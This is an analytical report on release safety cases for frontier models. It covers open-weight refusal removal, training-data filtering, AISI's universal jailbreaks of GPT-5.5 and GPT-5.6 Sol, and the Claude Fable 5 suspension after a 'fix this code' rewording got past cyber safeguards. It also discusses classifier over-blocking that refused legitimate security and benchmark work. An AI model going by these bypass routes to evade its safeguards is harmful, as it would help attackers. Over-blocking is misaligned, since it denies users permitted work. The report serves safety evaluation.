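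The baseline rose even during OpenAI's assessment. SecureBio had found that the retrained gpt-oss-120b generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available when the assessment began. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI then found them competitive with the retrained model. If the assessment had finished before they came out, the case for release would have been weaker, even though gpt-oss would have been just as capable.

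Models with equal scores may also carry different risks. Wallace and colleagues mention how easily people can retrain and run a model, and how often it makes things up. Because gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, it may be more useful to a small group than a larger model with the same score.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing refusals can't bring out knowledge that a model never learned. A developer can therefore try to strengthen the inability argument by filtering the model's training text.

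OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. The halving seems to have made little difference, since gpt-oss-120b with refusals removed did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not cut this way.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed documents on topics related to biological threats, such as dual-use virology. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main training phase and 9.4 per cent from the final one. A weaker version used a classifier in the final phase to restore documents that the list had flagged by mistake. The filtered models knew much less about the target topics, and the researchers saw no loss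 of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models withstood an attempt to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid one such safeguard but did not restore the filtered knowledge at all.

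This is still a modest obstacle in absolute terms. Each retraining run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can manage 100 steps of retraining can probably manage thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, but the attacker in OpenAI's assessment could afford that.

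Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it to answer well. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model might add little. This argument is more convincing when the user needs a single fact than when a novice needs a model to explain and combine many technical papers.

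They tested only small models, using multiple-choice questions about biology. They also suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. It is unclear how well filtering would work in cybersecurity, where much of the dangerous skill is ordinary programming.

### How far open models trailed in 2026

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would wait two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks and worked with vetted security partners during the delay. This may have given defenders a head start, but once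 Z.ai released the weights, users could remove any refusals it had strengthened in those two weeks.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past these refusals.

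Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability.

People disagree about how much harm follows when open models catch up with closed ones. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 has reached the cyber capability of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April. He had argued earlier in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had become public. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely kept that view but was no longer sure "fine" was the right word. Attackers can also misuse closed models, so the disclosures alone do not show how much open models contributed.

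Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff used open models to investigate because safeguards on closed models misclassified their work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because they help defenders.

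The lag suggests that developers of the best open models may no longer be able to make OpenAI's August 2025 argument for biology. OpenAI had begun treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. AISI warns that its cyber results do not carry over to other fields, but if open models also trailed by four to ten months in biology, the best of them would have reached that level between November 2025 and May 2026. Their developers could then no longer argue that their models lacked this capability, and a comparison with other open models would show only that similarly dangerous models were already available.

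## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: releases after testers had broken the safeguards

OpenAI can monitor the use of its closed models, ban accounts and repair safeguards after release, which it could not do if it released the models' weights. It relied on these measures when it released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks that got both models to help with cyberattacks before OpenAI settled their final safeguards.

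### The 2025 tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The testers could read OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also gave them versions of the assistant with some guardrails removed and switched off account bans for them.

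AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some concerned errors in OpenAI's configuration of the product that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testing the classifiers on their own would probably have missed these errors, because they arose from how the parts were connected.

By the end of testing, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak of the full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and eventually banned the account. This supports a claim about how difficult an attack is, but OpenAI published neither the hours the testers spent nor the number of warnings they triggered.

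The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT agent for a different failure, in which an outsider takes over an agent that is working for an innocent user. Its team found two software flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. But when the team combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The result is little evidence about refusals, but it shows that a weakness that seems harmless because of other protections can become serious when combined with another weakness.

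### GPT-5.5: a universal jailbreak in six hours

AISI found GPT-5.5 about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to a small group, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In two of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, though OpenAI's own report gives one success in ten. The network had no active defenders. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI cautioned that its capability tests do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from the public product.

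That difference depends on the safeguards, which AISI tested separately. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration fault, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

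OpenAI also reports in the card that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external red-teaming campaigns, but it doesn't say whether the configuration blocked AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group nevertheless found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. GPT-5.5 was generally available by 30 April 2026, when Willison (2026) linked to AISI's results. The blogger Zvi reports in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI opened a bounty programme for selected researchers to submit jailbreaks, so it evidently expected more to turn up.

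Because of the configuration fault, AISI's only published result concerned safeguards that OpenAI had since changed. The fault does not show that the final safeguards were weak, but the developer has the burden of proof, so a missing check counts against it even when nobody is to blame.

AISI's results could support restricting both Mythos and OpenAI's similar model, if the two are about equally capable, because testers broke the safeguards of one of them in six hours. The results could equally support The Decoder's suggestion that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution with Mythos, given that OpenAI had released its model to everyone.

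### GPT-5.6 Sol: a jailbreak in every round

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in two stages. On 26 June 2026 it began a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). In the system card for the preview, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient "for the preview period". The card's chapter on safeguards mentioned no tests by AISI. Thirteen days later OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for general release.

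OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) does include AISI's findings. AISI tested the cyber safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. They also appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, whereas the published attacks on Claude Opus 4 had made that model noticeably less capable.

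As in 2025, the testers had special access. They knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the monitor's reasoning, and immediately saw how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block every jailbreak that AISI reported before launch. AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the model for more than a month from 3 June, with similar access to the safeguards. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

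### Why OpenAI released the model anyway

OpenAI does not claim that GPT-5.6 Sol always refuses malicious requests. When it announced the preview, it wrote that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse", and in the July card it accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. Its stated aim is to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding one.

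The table reconstructs the case for release from the July card and compares each reason with AISI's findings.

| Reason for release | Published support | Effect of AISI's findings |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out the most serious attacks. | It produced no complete working exploit against well-defended software. | None, because this reason does not depend on refusals. |
| Attackers have to get past several layers. | On a set of difficult cases, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity. | Much weaker, at least for experts with special access |
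| OpenAI can detect and ban people who keep trying. | A description of the process, without figures | Unclear, because OpenAI does not say whether bans applied to the testers |
| Real attackers lack the testers' access. | A list of what the testers could see | The jailbreaks may take outsiders much longer to find. |
| OpenAI repairs jailbreaks that people report. | One automated attack fell from a 10% success rate to zero. | AISI expects similar jailbreaks to appear. |
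| Broad access helps defenders more than attackers. | The model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. | Attackers who find a jailbreak gain more than this reason assumes. |

These reasons support the claim that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI publishes no estimate of that harm and no numerical threshold for it. It gives up the claim that the model always refuses and claims only that getting past the safeguards takes "considerable time and effort", without specifying how many hours or what kind of attacker. The case also does not rest on improved refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol answered safely in 94.3 per cent of tests involving severe biological requests, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 at 95.8 per cent.

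The layers in the second row include a new kind of classifier that reads the model's internal signals and can pause an answer while a second check decides whether it is harmful. A fast classifier also picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a reasoning model, which blocks high-risk answers. On OpenAI's difficult test cases, this two-stage system caught 94.8 per cent of the high-risk biological activity, compared with 81.6 per cent for cyber. A likely reason for the gap is that malicious hackers and defenders ask for much the same help. The cyber figure was already in the preview card, so it was not a new reason for the wider release.

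OpenAI says its cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and admits that this inconveniences legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The chapter on safeguards does not give the monitors' false positive rate, so a reader cannot tell how much of the tenfold increase comes from stopping attackers.

### Why one block has to matter

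OpenAI is mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack using the model takes dozens to hundreds of steps. OpenAI argues that if every step needed its own jailbreak, the model would perform worse and the attacker's effort would rise exponentially.

Whether the effort required rises that fast depends on what happens after a block. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and each attempt at a step has a 50 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards. If a single block ended the project, practically nobody would finish. If the attacker could repeat the blocked step, the attack would take about 200 attempts on average. The effort would then rise in proportion to the number of steps, which is a much weaker deterrent.

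OpenAI's argument about separate jailbreaks therefore depends on account enforcement. About 100 of those 200 attempts would be blocked, and a developer that linked them to one person would have ample reason to act. Enforcement is much weaker against accounts that the developer cannot link, like those Sun and colleagues studied.

A universal jailbreak removes even this protection, because the safeguards then block few or none of the steps. AISI's jailbreaks worked across long tasks and preserved the model's skill, so they were the kind OpenAI had designed its safeguards to stop.

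### Attacks below the Critical level

The inability part of OpenAI's argument holds even if someone has a jailbreak, but it covers only the most serious attacks. OpenAI's policy defines two levels of cyber capability. A "High" model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A "Critical" model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or could devise and carry out, given only a general goal, new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical.

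Its main evidence is a test in which the model searched for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers, for days at a time. The model found promising weaknesses and some components of an exploit, but never turned them into a complete attack. The security company Irregular also found that the model had limitations against well-defended targets, though it discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used products. OpenAI concedes that such thresholds can't capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools.

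This argument is much weaker for organisations with poorer defences. GPT-5.6 Sol completed AISI's simulated company attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that it could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if it already had access to the network and someone directed it to attack. OpenAI's own threat model includes moderately skilled people with few resources who attack many poorly defended targets. The model is capable of such attacks, so the case for release has to rest on the safeguards.

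The safety case also has to rely on safeguards that work quickly. A network attack that takes an expert 20 hours could be over before OpenAI had reproduced the jailbreak, let alone fixed it. Clymer and colleagues left such fast harms as an open problem. OpenAI has a rapid response team, but the July card gives no figure for how long a fix takes.

### The version tested and the version released

A test of safeguards applies to one combination of model, classifiers, rules and product settings. If the developer later changes any of these, the safety case must give a reason to believe that the result still applies.

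For GPT-5.5, the fault in the version sent to AISI prevented the check that could have supplied this reason. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difficulty came from the testing process itself, because OpenAI changed the safeguards in response to AISI's findings. Changes made for that reason were probably improvements, but the card reports no round that AISI finished without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI had therefore either broken the version for general release or not yet tested it in full.

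Different models can also share a name. On 6 August OpenAI introduced a new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July model in Codex, its coding product, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) says the new model has the same safeguards. But some of these are classifiers that read a model's internal signals, and OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model because the signals differ. Results for the July classifiers are therefore only indirect evidence about the August ones, for which the August card lists no new outside test.

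The cyber capability results in the August card also come from near-final versions. OpenAI says it did no new training aimed at cyber skills between those versions and the final ones. A safety case needs this kind of reason, though training for other purposes can also improve hacking. A newer version can differ a lot from the one tested. After AISI published its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos Preview, it received a later version that did better and became the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

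A developer can close much of this gap by finalizing the configuration before the last round of testing and releasing it unchanged. If it has to make late changes, it can ask the testers to repeat their attacks on the live product. A retest would have been useful for GPT-5.5, because it was unclear whether a known jailbreak still worked.

### What a repair shows

Even a confirmed repair shows only that one attack has stopped working. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol barely reduced the model's capability. With the blocking safeguards switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it. With the first version of the safeguards running, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10 per cent of the tasks. After OpenAI's repairs, the attacker could solve none, but OpenAI reports that result only for this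 jailbreak.

How much a repair raises the cost of the next jailbreak depends on how many weaknesses remain. Suppose that a system has 30 separate weaknesses and that an expert would need 200 hours on average to find any particular one. The expert is looking for all of them at once, so the first takes only about 6.7 hours. (The calculation assumes that the search makes steady progress on every weakness.)

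| Weaknesses remaining | Average time to find the next one |
|---|---|
| 30 | 6.7 hours |
| 29 (after one repair) | 6.9 hours |
| 15 | 13.3 hours |
| 5 | 40 hours |
| 1 | 200 hours |

In this example, the first repair adds about 14 minutes. A developer makes faster progress if each repair removes several related weaknesses, and OpenAI says it used its automated attack to guide broader improvements. OpenAI considers a safeguard insufficient if it stops only a fixed set of known attacks.

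The best evidence that repairs generalise would be that each new jailbreak takes longer to find than the last. AISI's account of the 2025 biology tests provides some evidence of this kind, since universal jailbreaks had become harder to find by the end. The July card provides no comparable evidence for cyber. It reports that AISI often needed only hours to find a jailbreak, but not whether later rounds took longer than earlier ones.

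### Two ways to interpret the testers' access

OpenAI stresses that real attackers lack the advantages AISI had, which matters a great deal for someone starting from scratch. An ordinary user sees little more than a refusal or a block, while AISI's experts could read why the monitor had objected and revise their attempt. Ordinary users also risk losing their accounts. "Six hours" or "within hours" therefore probably understates how long a single outsider of equal skill would need.

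FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits this interpretation because they could not see the safeguards. But they used only fixed attacks, and OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between AISI's tests and FAR.AI's, so the two results don't show how much of the difference came from access.

The other interpretation is that AISI's experts found early what many outsiders will find later. If special access made the search 20 times faster, six hours for AISI would correspond to 120 hours for an equally skilled outsider, or 12 weeks at ten hours a week. If 100 such outsiders each spent two hours a week and their efforts added up, one of them would succeed in about four days. If they were only a tenth as skilled, it would take about six weeks.

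The first interpretation is more convincing for a claim about how much effort one attacker needs in the days after release. The second is more convincing for a claim about risk over months of public use, because the developer has to consider the most successful attacker and everyone who copies the resulting jailbreak. Account bans weaken the second interpretation somewhat, since searching for a jailbreak triggers warnings, but nobody has published how quickly OpenAI acts on them.

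Giving testers special access makes a test more conservative, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. If the safeguards survive such a test, the developer has strong evidence that they work. If they fail, the developer can still argue that ordinary attackers would need much longer to break them, but it has to say how much longer and why. It could measure the difference by giving two equally skilled teams the same requests and letting only one see inside the safeguards. OpenAI published no such comparison for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

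## Claude Fable 5: thousands of hours of testing and a government suspension

Outside testers broke GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in every round, and OpenAI still released it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. Three days later, Anthropic withdrew the model because of US export controls. The government had learned of a report that Fable 5 would find software flaws if users reworded the request. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether the model should have refused.

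### What Anthropic claimed at release

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the service passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete such requests.

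The case for release therefore combined a block on Fable 5 with an inability argument about Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests because the classifiers keep passing the work to Opus 4.8. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer makes a similar comparison with a weaker model. Anthropic's comparison holds only for requests that the classifiers catch.

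At launch, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing its classifiers had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Three days later, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent "thousands of hours in total" on testing. The larger figure may include testers not counted in the smaller one.

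By the rule of three, 1,000 hours of testing without a success are compatible with a true rate of up to one universal jailbreak in about 330 hours. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. If one in 100,000 of 200 million users spent an hour looking for a jailbreak, they would add 2,000 hours of searching, enough for about six successes at that rate. Six is a pessimistic figure because most users are much less skilled than professional testers, but the public can still quickly exceed a red team's effort.

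Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that Fable 5's cyber safeguards could be broken, calling this "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In its 12 June statement, it added that probably no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very resource-intensive, and to detect and stop the ones that worked. To help, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days.

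Anthropic's claim is about how much effort a universal jailbreak takes, although Anthropic does not specify the number of hours or the type of attacker. The claim does not rule out narrow jailbreaks that reveal some cyber information.

### The suspension

Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards had at first stopped it from looking for. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone. Kahn says it is unclear why Amazon had tested the model or when it first contacted Anthropic.

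On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

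The episode is evidence for one part of a safety case like Clymer and colleagues', the promise to restrict access if the risk rises too far. Anthropic showed that it could withdraw a closed model from all its customers at once. But people who were using the model to defend their systems also lost access, so a developer might hesitate to withdraw a model without an order.

### What Amazon's researchers found

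Amazon's report is not public. The most detailed account is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs the company and whom Anthropic asked to review the report. It says that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when the researchers wrote "fix this code" instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

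Moussouris argues that the safeguards did not fail here, because defenders need a model that can repair code and check the repair. Kahn points out that a model must find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. Both descriptions are accurate, and as with Irregular's two requests about cloud storage, the wording changed but the technical work was much the same.

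On 12 June, Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The finding disproves any claim that Fable 5 always refused to look for flaws, but it is consistent with testers having found no universal jailbreak, because the technique unlocked only one kind of task. Whether the technique made attackers more dangerous depends on what they could already do with other models.

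### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and reports that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

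Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, since its best model was off the market. It chose the models, ran the tests and published no success rates, so a reader can't tell whether Haiku 4.5 succeeded on the first attempt or the fiftieth. Some of the flaws were already public, and the weaker models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

About 100 security professionals supported Anthropic's general point in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. Kahn reports that they named several other models capable of similar code reviews. But Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. The other signatories could judge what AI models in general can do, but not what the researchers had found. According to The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris said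 Anthropic was not paying her.

The comparison also leaves open the more important question of whether the technique works on harder flaws. Anthropic describes the flaws in the demonstration as relatively simple, so it isn't surprising that weaker models found them too. A harder test would use the same technique on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, but Anthropic reports no such test. If Fable 5 found and repaired those flaws, the technique would give attackers something new.

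### The government's reasons

The public knows little about the government's reasoning. According to Anthropic, the order cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, and by that evening the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

If the government considered any working jailbreak sufficient grounds for suspension, it was holding Anthropic to a claim the company had not made, that the model always refuses malicious requests. Anthropic's main objection assumes that this was the standard. The company argued that applying it to every developer would effectively end the release of new leading models. This is plausible, since testers have found at least narrow jailbreaks for every system they have examined closely.

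According to the open letter, the government's reason was instead that Fable 5 gave attackers a unique increase in capability. That would be a claim about risk, and the comparison with weaker models would be evidence against it.

Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic had angered the White House by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". According to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner asked whether objective security concerns were behind the decision, noting that the administration had been willing to weaken other export controls and had been openly hostile to Anthropic.

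CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, later tested the safeguards from before and after the incident. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This would be better evidence if CAISI had published its methods and results.

The US government had also red-teamed the model before release, so its participation evidently did not amount to approval. Anthropic has since promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to tell them promptly about significant jailbreaks. A developer that lists government testing as evidence in a safety case should state what the testers examined and whether they accepted the conclusion.

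### The safety margin

Anthropic had expected its classifiers to make mistakes, so it set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests the *safety margin*. Anthropic says it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing it would frustrate users.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a classifier scores each request between 0 and 1 and blocks those above a chosen threshold. Suppose also that 100 of 10,000 cybersecurity requests are harmful.

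| Threshold | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 of 100 | 50 of 9,900 (0.5%) |
| 0.2 | 2 of 100 | 600 of 9,900 (6%) |
| 0.05 | 1 of 100 | 2,500 of 9,900 (25%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 stops eight more harmful requests and blocks 550 more harmless ones, about 69 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 0.05 stops only one more harmful request and blocks another 1,900 harmless ones.

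The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker's wording lowers every score by 0.3. A harmful request that would have scored 0.7 now scores 0.4, which gets past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.2. At the lower threshold, the jailbreak unlocks only requests that would otherwise score between 0.2 and 0.5, and most of those are harmless. Anthropic places every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in this minor category. A jailbreak that lowered scores by 0.6 would let through much more dangerous requests.

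The margin mostly affects legitimate users. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards would activate in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security. If they activated in 5 per cent of a million sessions, and attackers accounted for 100 of the million, at least 49,900 of the 50,000 affected sessions would belong to legitimate users. Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers refused between 0.036 and 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic in testing. The rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests, but the safeguards on Fable 5 appear to have interrupted users far more often.

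An average over all users also hides how often the safeguards affect people who work in security, biology or software testing. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On the programming benchmark ProgramBench, Fable 5 handed every task to Opus 4.8. A large safety margin can therefore make it harder for outsiders to check what the model can do.

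Anthropic can change the margin after release. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic has narrowed the margin for biology, so the classifier now blocks many fewer harmless requests. A jailbreak that only just failed against the wider margin might succeed against the narrower one. A safety case that relies on the margin would therefore need new tests whenever the developer narrows it.

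### Which requests Fable 5 should refuse

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cyber requests its classifiers are supposed to block. It has four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised attempts to break into a client's systems, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
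| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws, responding to an attack | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

"Fix this code" could belong to any of the last three categories. If somebody has already identified the flaw, the request is benign. If the model has to find the flaw itself, the request is low-risk when other models could also find it and high-risk when they could not. The user may not know which of these applies. A classifier would need information about the code's flaws and what every competing model can do, and the request provides neither.

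The categories also change as competitors improve. Several other models might be able to find by December a flaw that only Fable 5 could find in June, and looking for it would then move from high-risk to low-risk. A developer that reports how often its model refuses high-risk requests therefore has to give the date of its list of high-risk requests as well as the date of the test.

The case in which Fable 5 wrote exploit code is harder to reconcile with this list. Anthropic counts writing exploits as high-risk and says that it blocks their automatic generation. It makes an exception for finding flaws that other models can find, but not for writing exploits that other models can write. On a literal reading of the list, the safeguards failed to block something they were supposed to stop, but Anthropic describes everything the technique produced as routine defensive work. A defender might well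 need such code to confirm that a repair works, so it is difficult to sort these requests by their content alone.

The choice of list determines both error rates that a safety case would report. Suppose a security firm asks Fable 5 to test a client's network with the client's permission, and the classifier blocks the request. The firm would call this a false positive because its request was harmless, but under Anthropic's list the classifier worked as intended. Similarly, Amazon's result is a missed harmful request if the list prohibits finding flaws, but a correct answer if the list prohibits only finding difficult flaws.

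If a developer publishes such a list before release, outsiders can test the system against it. A list published after a dispute is weaker evidence, because the developer already knows which requests its system answered. Others may also reject the list. Moussouris complains of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders", while the government evidently thought the safeguards let too much through. A developer cannot satisfy both by improving its classifiers, because the two sides disagree about what to block.

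### What the repair covers

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The percentage covers only one technique, so it is not a refusal rate for harmful cyber requests in general and is little guide to how the classifier would handle a new technique with the same result. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording and the code. The test may have been quite small, since by the rule of three, about 300 blocked attempts in a row would be enough to support a figure of 99 per cent.

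The percentage also doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by retrying, because Anthropic does not say whether the classifier errs at random or always on the same few requests.

The repair also made the assistant less useful, as Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris of Luta Security had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic's result suggests that she was wrong about whether a classifier could block the technique, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful.

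Anthropic's own account implies that most of what the new classifier blocks is harmless. The company maintains that Amazon's technique produced only routine defensive work, so blocking the technique also blocks such work. The service then passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic says could find the same flaws, so an attacker who repeated Amazon's experiment might get much the same answers.

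The repair would matter more if the technique also worked for flaws that only Fable 5 can find, because the new classifier would then be removing real uplift. Anthropic has published no evidence that the technique works for such flaws. The strongest reason for the repair may have been that the government wanted it.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reported that its July test of fixed attacks found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The tests of Fable 5 do not directly apply to Fable 5.2, a later model for which Gray Swan was publishing results by December.

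### Two scales for the severity of a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic began drafting a scale for rating cyberattack jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a framework that also rates these jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, calls the two strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's.

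| What is scored | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of task it works on | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How little effort and skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment |
| How easily an attacker could find or obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
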